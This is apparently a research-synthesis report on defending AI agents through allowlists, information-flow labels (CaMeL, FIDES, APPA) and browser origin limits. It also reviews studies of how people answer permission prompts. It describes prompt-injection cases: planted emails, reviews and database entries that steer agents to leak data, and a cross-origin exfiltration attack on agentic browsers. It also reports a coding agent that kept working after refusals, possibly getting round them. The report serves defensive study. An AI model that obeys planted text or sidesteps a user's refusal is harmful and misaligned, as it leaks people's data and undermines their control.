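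Agents that run with no user present need a separate rule, because nobody can answer a request for approval. Yao and colleagues found that Codex CLI refused calls to their delete tool in this situation. Crush approves calls automatically when no user is present, although its users might reasonably expect the opposite because it asks before nearly every call when they are there.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code can drop a blocked server without telling the user that policy is the reason, and advises administrators to announce new restrictions beforehand. Servers can also become allowed without notice. Recent versions of Claude Code no longer check most of the servers in the administrator's fixed file against the allowlist, so if a company had used the allowlist to block some of those servers, they would start loading after the update.

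Anthropic recommends testing the fixed file with two checks. The administrator first lists the servers on a managed machine. If a user's own servers still appear, Claude Code isn't reading the file. The administrator then tries to add a made-up server at example.com, which Claude Code should refuse before it contacts anything.

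## How should an agent treat web pages, emails and documents from new origins?

Even when the host enforces the allowlist perfectly, an approved connector can deliver text from people nobody has approved. The support company's mailbox holds messages from the finance director and from strangers, and its shared drive can hold a contract a customer drafted.

The company could extend its allowlist to block every unapproved website and sender. That might suit an agent that only checks delivery dates on three suppliers' sites, but it would end most research, because people usually search the web to find pages they don't already know. Ordinary browsing also involves several sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another.

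### Reading a text without trusting it

The alternative is information-flow control, which lets the agent read new text but labels it untrusted and uses the label to limit what the agent may do next. Microsoft's Non-Business group places similar restrictions on each new connector as a whole, while a label can apply to a single email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for agents. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent derives something from several inputs, the result is untrusted if any input is (T ⊔ U = U), and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may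 read a text that draws on both.

A model's output counts as derived from everything in its context, since nobody can reliably trace which input produced which words. A summary of nine emails from colleagues and one from a stranger is therefore untrusted.

Before each tool call, the host can check two conditions:

- **Trusted action:** the model decided to make the call in a context that contained only trusted data.
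- **Permitted flow:** everyone who would receive the data is already allowed to read it.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) require a trusted action for calls with consequences, such as a payment. They accept either condition for tools that send data out, and always allow calls without consequences.

### An email that asks for a file

Suppose an employee asks the agent to go through the morning's email and deal with anything urgent. In one message, a sender at an unknown address claims to be from the company's auditors and asks for the customer list on the shared drive. The table shows how the labels on the agent's context change.

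| Step | What the host does | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee gives the task | Accepts the request as trusted | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the email | Labels the text untrusted | Untrusted | The employee and the sender |
| The agent opens the customer list, which all staff may read | Allows the call, because it only reads | Untrusted | The employee |
| The agent tries to send the list to the sender | Refuses, or asks the employee | Untrusted | The employee |

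The last call fails both conditions. The host doesn't have to determine whether the email is genuine, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker. The host would also refuse a real auditor's request until the employee approved the transfer.

The agent can send the list if the employee names the auditor and the file in the original request and the agent sends it before reading any mail. The decision is then trusted, and the host assumes that the employee means to share the list. If the stranger asks only for a public product manual, the agent can send that too. The decision is untrusted, but the stranger is allowed to read the manual.

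All this depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a company could choose to trust mail from its own domain. But an employee might forward a stranger's message, and the stranger's text would arrive under the employee's label. For shared documents, Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed integrity label that lists everyone who could have written the text. When the agent combines two documents, it combines their lists.

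### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Under the simplest version of this scheme, one email from a stranger stops the agent from doing anything consequential for the rest of the session. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the tools. Both draw on an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

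In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program before it sees any data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there. Text planted in the email can't add a step to the program, but it could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which was a flaw in Willison's original design.

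CaMeL closes that gap by running the program in its own interpreter, which records that the address came from the email. The interpreter sends the message without asking the user only if the user's rules already allow that address. Someone has to write and maintain those rules, and Willison doubts that ordinary users will do this well.

FIDES lets the planning model work one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the host stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, or have the quarantined model answer a question about it. For a question such as whether an email contains a meeting request, the host can restrict the answer to yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let the planner act on such an answer, since the sender can influence only one bit of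 it. The planner can also read the text itself, but its context then becomes untrusted.

Hidden text can still do some harm in both systems. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, which the agent would then deliver. In CaMeL, untrusted data can also affect which branch of the program runs. If the program escalates urgent tickets, a customer can get a ticket escalated by making it sound urgent.

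### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually use the AgentDojo benchmark to measure how much such restrictions reduce task completion. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injections. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
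|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, these figures average about 82%, 41% and 52%. Hiding the text recovers some of the points lost to the checks, but the agent still loses 30 points. Kolluri and colleagues give the same figure, up to 30%, for the loss from CaMeL and FIDES on this benchmark.

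The checks stopped every attack, while 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. However, the researchers had labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

A strict policy ought to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Other failures came from the model, which confused variable names or opened variables it didn't need. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

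Results with newer models are consistent with this. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, in which a lead agent delegates to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, CaMeL can't add a step when a search result shows that the task needs one. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL took significantly longer than defences that filter the text or adjust the prompt.

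Even the strongest models may still need this protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods broke every leading model they tried. Attacks from a published benchmark were much less effective. When Peters-Gill and colleagues used them against agents without CaMeL, none of the 949 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5.

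Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers measure the effect of protection on an agent's usefulness. Earlier tests compared a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected one that could do anything without asking. But products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions. When approvals are counted, an ordinary agent running o3-mini completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing one, while FIDES completed 50.1%.

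Their own system, Prudentia, raised this to 59.1% by telling the planner about the labels and rules, so it can look for a route that needs no approval. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark and FIDES about 37, with similar completion rates. These counts exclude tasks the agent failed to complete, so a real user would see more requests. Even so, companies that already make employees confirm each action have a good reason to use labels, which would let them ask less often.

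### When one agent passes text to another

Labels give no protection if the system drops them as data passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a lead agent summarised the result, and a notification agent sent the message. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

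The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. The lead agent then put its summary into the instructions it wrote for the notification agent, which treated all of those instructions as coming from its user. The notification agent sent the message to Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The proposed remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with the two channels. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the two channels than with ordinary CaMeL.

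Files and memory need the same care. When an agent writes to a location, *Kairos* (2026) requires that location to inherit the labels of everything the agent read beforehand. Otherwise, an agent could save a stranger's text in a note on Monday, then read it back on Tuesday and treat it as its own.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

A browser agent meets new origins faster than any other kind of agent, often several on one page. In December 2025, Google announced Agent Origin Sets for Chrome's agent. As Parker describes the design, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent can read content from "read-only" origins, and it can also click and type on "read-writable" ones. Chrome doesn't show the model anything from other origins, including adverts and other frames embedded in a page the agent can read.

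Before the planner visits a new origin, a gating function checks whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. For page visits, this function is a separate model that doesn't see web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. The approved origins form a temporary allowlist. All other origins are denied by default, but the gating function can automatically add new ones in seconds.

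Suppose an employee asks the agent to read headset reviews and order the best one from the office supplier. The gating function should make the review site read-only and the supplier's site both readable and writable. Suppose also that a planted review contains an instruction to look up the company's bank balance and post it on a forum. If the gating function works, the agent can't read the bank's site or type on the forum. Data from the listed origins can reach only the writable ones, so any leak is limited to what the agent could pass to the supplier.

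A web address can also carry stolen data, because the model could write a user's bank balance into a link and then open it. Chrome therefore checks the links the model generates and allows only known, public addresses.

The planted review could still lead the agent to order the wrong headset. Chrome is designed to pause for the user before a purchase, so the user may catch the mistake. An origin can also be too broad a unit for controlling access. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the private and public code repositories were all on GitHub, so an allowlist that included GitHub would not have prevented that leak.

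The first version Google released tracked only the read-writable origins. Parker explained that Google needed to see how the limits affected real tasks before it could get the balance right. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (August 2026) repeated that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but did not mention whether it now keeps a separate read-only list.

### Agentic browsers and the same-origin policy

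Chrome's lists extend the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading another site's pages. The policy keeps a malicious site in one tab from reading the bank page a user is logged in to in another. An agent that reads both pages and types into either can carry data between them.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. In their attack, the user visits a malicious page that embeds a page from another site, then asks the agent for a summary. The attacker plants instructions for the agent to include the embedded page in the summary and enter the summary in a form, which automatically submits it to the attacker.

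The full attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for it, so only the model's resistance to prompt injection could prevent it. The finding on Chrome is surprising because the full design of Agent Origin Sets would hide an unrelated embedded page, though the simpler first version of that design may explain the result.

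An attacker could steal data this way only from pages that allow other sites to embed them, and many sensitive pages don't. Google, Microsoft and Brave acknowledged the report, while OpenAI declined it because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. At the time, Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security and more limited agents than the other browsers. The vendors may have changed their browsers since.

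Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that an agent can carry data between sites even without an attacker. For example, an agent that summarises everything visible on a page and types the summary into a text box may include content from a page embedded from another site. They built SOPGuard, which labels each piece of data with its origin and carries the label over to anything the agent writes from that data. Before the agent enters data on a site with a different origin, the browser asks the user.

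SOPGuard stopped every such transfer in the researchers' own benchmark and added between 2% and 6% to the running time. But it would also ask the user for permission before the agent moved Parker's ingredients into the shopping cart. Like any browser permission prompt, this helps only if the user reads it. Chrome's gating function asks the user less often and relies more on a model to judge what is relevant.

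### Do labels spread until everything is untrusted?

Because the least-trusted rule can only lower trust, an agent that remembers what it read may hold nothing that is still trusted after a day's work. The host will then refuse or question every consequential action. Researchers call this label creep. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can get lost when a model paraphrases and combines its inputs, but that treating everything derived from those inputs as untrusted could block much of the agent's useful work.

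Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could help in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They spread tasks of 20 tool calls across several agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. They studied confidentiality, but an untrusted label spreads by the same rule.

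With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing every message through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout. Direct links between all the agents matched the ideal. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Using more agents reduced the spread, but 20 directly linked agents have 190 connections to monitor, compared with 10 for five.

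None of these arrangements stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their simulation had no way to remove them and didn't include a language model, so it models the strictest form of the rule and doesn't measure how many tasks would fail.

One way to limit label creep is to hide untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does, so that the planner's context stays trusted. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent read the text in a temporary branch, which is a copy of the conversation so far. The branch returns an answer from a fixed set of options, and the main conversation keeps its old label. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected test runs, and the agents scored between 64.2% and 91% on the researchers' measure of useful work. A planted instruction can still make the branch return the wrong option,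 so the administrator has to decide which answers are safe to trust.

APPA also lets an agent work with results from tools that nobody has labelled yet. The host marks these results "unknown" and refuses any later action that depends on the missing label until an approved procedure supplies it. A company could then try out a new connector without labelling all its data first.

Other replies try to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which inputs influenced an answer, regenerates the answer from those inputs alone and gives it only their labels. This would help when the context includes a stranger's email that the answer doesn't use, but *Kairos* still describes tracking single values through a model as an open problem. A host could also relabel a document as trusted after it passes a prompt-injection detector, but Costa and colleagues warn that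 this can weaken the guarantee because detectors make mistakes.

The remaining option is to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten jobs. If the user endorses the email as trusted, the agent can do all ten without asking again, whereas approving each action would interrupt the user ten times. But if an attacker planted the eighth job, the user has to notice it while reading the email, because the agent won't ask before doing it.

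*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) measured how often an agent that keeps trust labels on its long-term memory has to ask the user such questions. When the software enforced the labels, it blocked every simple planted item, but the agent had to consult the user on 14% of requests, whichever of six models it used. When the model could see the labels but the software did not enforce them, protection depended on whether the model respected them, as with the written allowlists that Uppala tested. The user was simulated, so the 14% figure measures how often a person would have to answer, not how carefully they would do it.

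## Do people decide well when they are asked for permission?

Default-ask policies, destructive tools that wait for confirmation and trust labels can all lead to a permission prompt. These prompts protect users only if they think before answering. Browser makers have shown users such prompts for years and can measure the responses of hundreds of millions of people. Studies of agent prompts are newer and much smaller, and their results are worse.

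### Chrome's notification prompts

A website needs permission before it can send notifications to people who aren't visiting it. The browser treats permission as refused until the user decides.

In *"Shhh...be quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (2021), Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues analysed more than 800 million responses to notification permission prompts from ten days in March 2020. Notification requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. The average desktop user granted 12% of these requests, denied 15%, closed 37% without choosing and ignored 36%. On Android, the average user granted 23%, denied 54%, closed 19% and ignored 3%.

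The design of the prompt probably explains much of this difference. Desktop users could keep browsing with the prompt open, while Android users had to deal with it before they could see the page. Bilogrevic and colleagues believe this had a significant influence, though they couldn't separate it from other differences between phones and computers.

The team then designed a quieter prompt, a small crossed-out bell that shows notifications are off and lets users turn them on. In September 2019, small random groups of people using Chrome's test version got this design on every website. Grants fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the variant. Most people who would have clicked "Allow" on the ordinary prompt either didn't want notifications enough to click a small icon or didn't notice they could. In both cases, a grant on the ordinary prompt is weaker evidence of what someone wants than it seems.

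Chrome therefore used the quiet prompt only for people who had denied three requests in a row and on a list of websites whose visitors mostly refused. In an experiment with more than 40 million users, this reduced unnecessary actions, such as denying a request, by up to 30%, while grants fell by less than 5%. On the listed websites, 30% of visitors still got the ordinary prompt so that Chrome could detect sites that had improved and remove them from the list.

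These rules affected few people and few websites. In *Don't Interrupt Me*, Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) replaced the three-denial rule with a model that predicts whether someone will grant a request. It uses the person's recent answers, the type of permission and whether they have just clicked or typed on the page. In June 2023, the model selected the design for 43% of notification prompts on desktop computers, and it selected the quiet design 96% of the time. Users granted about 1% of the quieted requests.

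This measure counts people who never saw the quiet prompt as people who didn't want notifications, so it doesn't establish 99% accuracy. Harbach and colleagues also surveyed 13,109 users while a quiet prompt was on their screen, and 51% hadn't noticed it. Of those who answered questions about overriding it, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request, but only 40% picked a method that would have helped them do so.

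Still, 84% of survey respondents found quieting at least moderately helpful, and only 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. Only 1.3% of the people invited started the survey, so respondents may not be typical. But a mistake here usually means missing some updates from a website, which is a minor loss.

### Which requests people grant

People grant some permission requests. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) covers four permissions, using 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. The table separates prompts that appeared within five seconds of a click or keystroke on the page from those that didn't.

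| Permission | Allowed, no recent click | Allowed, after a click | Ignored, no recent click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 10.4% | 19.9% | 42.9% |
| Location | 9.0% | 27.4% | 53.8% |
| Microphone | 60.9% | 65.1% | 9.2% |
| Camera | 66.8% | 70.3% | 9.2% |

Websites presumably ask for a camera or microphone mostly when a visitor is trying to use one, for example to join a video call. Many ask to send notifications in order to bring visitors back. People seem to recognise the difference and grant the permissions they need for their own task.

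Harbach also collected 25,706 survey responses from users who had just dealt with a prompt. Most gave at least one reason that Harbach considered rational, even when they had closed or ignored the prompt. They were more likely to see a personal benefit and to feel they knew enough about the request when a site requested camera or microphone access.

For these four permissions, 83.9% of prompts appeared without a recent click. Firefox doesn't let websites ask about notifications in that situation. This filter seems reasonable, since the table shows that people were much more likely to grant location and notification requests after a click. However, there is little sign that people decide better after a click, since it made no substantial difference to how easy they found the decision or whether they gave a rational reason for it.

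Chrome's developers now try to avoid permission prompts where they can. In *Discouraging the use of permission prompts*, a message to a web security mailing list, Marian, Serena and colleagues wrote that they wanted to stop designers of new browser features from "using a prompt to make it safe". They listed alternatives that had worked for other features.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

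Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of agent permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

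The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer had let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this approval fatigue, a decline in attention from answering many permission prompts. The automated reviewer's results didn't change with session length.

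The study's testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the change, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The figures also measure only how many dangerous commands were caught, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its automated reviewer blocked in this experiment. It published the results to explain why it was making that reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even if people at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, though, they would still miss more than half.

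In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a failure in itself. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the whole approach before the work starts, and users probably have opinions about it that they don't have about a single command. People can evidently disagree with an agent when they care about the question.

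Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated reviewer. A language model graded the harm. Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to the two methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

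For high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on), Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves, despite the poor results from human reviewers. This makes more sense for a user who faces three important questions a week, because the testers who did worst had already answered at least 50 in one session.

### Do rules set in advance help?

If people tire of prompts, one possible remedy is to let them decide once. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for those tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

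One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

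| | User decides every action | Model decides or asks | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules cut the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for differences between actions and for their order, the third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the first and 14.5 points less than the second, though the difference from the second group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The third group's time saving over the first wasn't statistically reliable either.

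The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the prompts arrived, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might be glad of $12 travel insurance they hadn't thought to request. But participants had answered questions about similar actions before the simulation, and they later approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions of a kind they had answered "never" to.

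The "ask" rules can't fully explain why this group approved the same actions so much more often than the others did. It saw prompts only for the categories it had marked "ask", so the groups weren't responding to the same set of prompts. Choosing "ask" may have felt like a precaution and made people less careful afterwards, but Yan didn't test this.

In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so it made no dangerous mistakes, but users then approved nearly half of them. An automated reviewer that escalates uncertain actions to a person therefore still depends on that person to reject overreach.

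"Never" rules worked better. Participants wrote just 16 of them, which blocked 31 overreach actions but also 11 that the user's own tasks required. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would not have blocked anything the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that all of these actions would be overreach, and keeping the choice open probably seemed reasonable.

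Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company therefore can't expect its employees to notice that a permission system protects them poorly.

The people who decided every action in Yan's study stopped about 60% of overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The two tasks were too different to compare directly. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions", and more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach. Anthropic's testers read commands, only one of which was dangerous.

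Careful reading is hard to justify when dangerous prompts are rare. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. A developer would then spend nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command. People who stop reading aren't necessarily being foolish, even though they may eventually approve a command that deletes a database.

### What developers say they do

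Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time.

These are self-reports, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media. People probably pay less attention than they report. Nearly half of developers said they read carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% detection rate, although the two studies involved different people.

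The answers are more useful for showing which requests people scrutinize. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. These habits are sensible protection against accidental damage, but not against prompt injection.

Speed was a common reason for not reading permission requests. One interviewee said that careful approval defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after repeatedly seeing similar requests. A third approved requests without much thought when there was a deadline.

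Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. This applies to hosts that learn from their users. If an employee approves 40 ticket searches in a row, the host might reasonably infer that searches are fine. But if the employee was approving everything to meet a deadline, the same record would lead the host to permit deletions too.

A user who refuses a request may not know whether the agent has respected the refusal. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or bypassed the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that hosts let users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user could forbid an agent only from reading a password file, or from attempting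 anything that needs the password.

### When the agent explains why it needs something

A good explanation should help people decide, but the party that wants the permission usually writes it. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* found explanations on about 85,000 of more than 770,000 web pages. Harbach cites research on Android in which apps that gave a reason for their request were refused half as often as apps that didn't. Either an honest or a misleading explanation could have that effect.

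Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied permission decisions for AI agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by telling it which personal data it could share with which tools. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. Every question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much data.

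Participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when the assistant presented it as necessary, but refused 62.5% of the time when they had already worked out that it wasn't. People made better decisions when they understood the task well enough to check the agent's claim. But users often delegate a task to avoid working out how to do it, so they may lack that understanding.

Participants often withheld social security numbers even when the task required them, but shared the name of a Slack workspace in 88.9% of the cases where it wasn't necessary. No participant answered every item correctly. The scenarios were imaginary, so people may behave differently with real data from their own accounts.

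Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicted each person's choices with 85.1% accuracy. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left 74.1% of cases without a prediction. Such a model could spare users some prompts. However, accuracy here means agreement with the person's own choices, and these participants tended to share too much.

### What carries over from browsers to agents

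Some lessons from Chrome apply directly. Users have limited attention, and requests unrelated to their task waste it. Timing also matters. Bilogrevic and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people interrupted during a task made twice as many errors as people interrupted between tasks. A default-ask policy interrupts the agent's work by design, and often the user's too, if they have started something else while the agent runs.

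The biggest difference is that someone can refuse a website's notifications and still read the page, while refusing an agent's request may stop the task they gave it or leave the agent to look for a worse way of doing it. Camera and microphone prompts, most of which people grant, are therefore a better comparison.

Inattention also has opposite effects in browsers and agents. On a desktop browser, a user who ignores a prompt has in effect refused, and can keep browsing. An agent waiting for approval can't continue, so a user who wants the work done has to answer, and "Allow" is the quickest way to resume it. Android users had to answer too, and mostly clicked "Block", but that took them straight to the page they wanted. In both cases, people in a hurry may choose whichever answer lets them carry on.

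Browsers also ask about a short list of permissions whose names most people understand, while an agent can ask to run a command that it has just written and that nobody has seen before. Chrome can also use the answers of millions of other visitors to identify websites whose requests are unwelcome. A platform could do the same for a popular connector, but it would have no such answers to use when an agent asks to change one company's files.

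Quietly refusing an agent access to a tool works only when the agent can finish its task without it. Suppose the support company's agent tries a newly added tool for rating customers while it drafts a reply. The host could refuse, log the attempt for the administrator and let the agent finish the draft. But if the agent needs a new tool to open the ticket, a quiet refusal would leave the employee wondering why nothing had happened.

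### Prompts with narrower choices

Most permission prompts offer poor choices. "Allow once" soon leads to another prompt, and "Always allow" can cover far more than the user has in mind. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs permission to email a brochure to a customer. If the user chooses "Always allow", the agent can later email any file to anyone without asking.

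Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a proxy that lets users approve a limited range of tool calls, such as sending one file to one recipient or reading anywhere in one folder. ConLeash describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what effects the call has. It allows a new call automatically if all four fall within something the user has already approved. Otherwise, it asks again.

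Suppose a user lets the agent search the folder /project/sales/. Later searches there run without a prompt. If the agent then tries to search /home/, ConLeash prompts the user again, because the tool is the same but the location is outside the approved folder. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as "never send non-project files to outsiders", and no later approval overrides them.

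In a study with 16 participants, people chose "Always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with an ordinary prompt. The ConLeash approvals covered only a limited set of calls, so the higher rate is less worrying than it would normally be. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls without asking because they fell within earlier approvals. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

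Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" just to make prompts go away, and only 3 read prompts carefully. The design is meant to accommodate these habits by offering narrower options, so that a hasty click grants less access. But someone who chooses a narrower option without reading the prompt can still approve a bad request when the agent goes too far.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. In 291 of these calls, the agent went beyond what the user had approved earlier. If users had permanently approved whole tools, none of these calls would have been flagged. ConLeash caught 278, or between five and six per session. That is few enough warnings for someone to read, although the first approvals and any false alarms would add to the number.

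ConLeash uses a language model to work out the four properties of each call, and the model can get them wrong. This step took 4.69 seconds per call unless the result had been prepared in advance. The design also assumes that servers aren't malicious, so it doesn't replace a review of new servers.

All 16 participants wrote prohibitions for the three tasks that called for them, and ConLeash applied 45 of the 48 correctly. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Yan's participants, by contrast, rarely chose "never". Part of the difference is that Li and colleagues had told people to write a constraint, but it's also easier to forbid sending one tax form than to forbid sending anything. Yan also suggests narrower rules. A host could propose them after detecting a pattern, for example by offering to allow messages to one colleague while still asking about new recipients.

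Prompts could also show whether people can undo an action. Salerno and colleagues found that developers already consider this when they decide, and recommend that prompts include it. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, instead of an approval prompt. The support company could use a countdown when the agent closes a ticket, since an employee can reopen it. It could keep a full prompt for deletion, showing the number of tickets, the customers' names and a warning that the vendor erases deleted tickets after a month.

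## What have firewalls and other allowlists shown?

An allowlist replaces many permission prompts with decisions that an administrator makes beforehand. Administrators have used allowlists for decades to control network traffic, programs and the scripts on web pages. Some official rules require denying everything else. Under a US military security requirement, republished on the site STIG Viewer (2025), firewalls must block traffic between separate parts of a network by default. But researchers who examined real allowlists often found that the lists let through far more than one would expect from a default-deny policy.

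### How a firewall works through its rules

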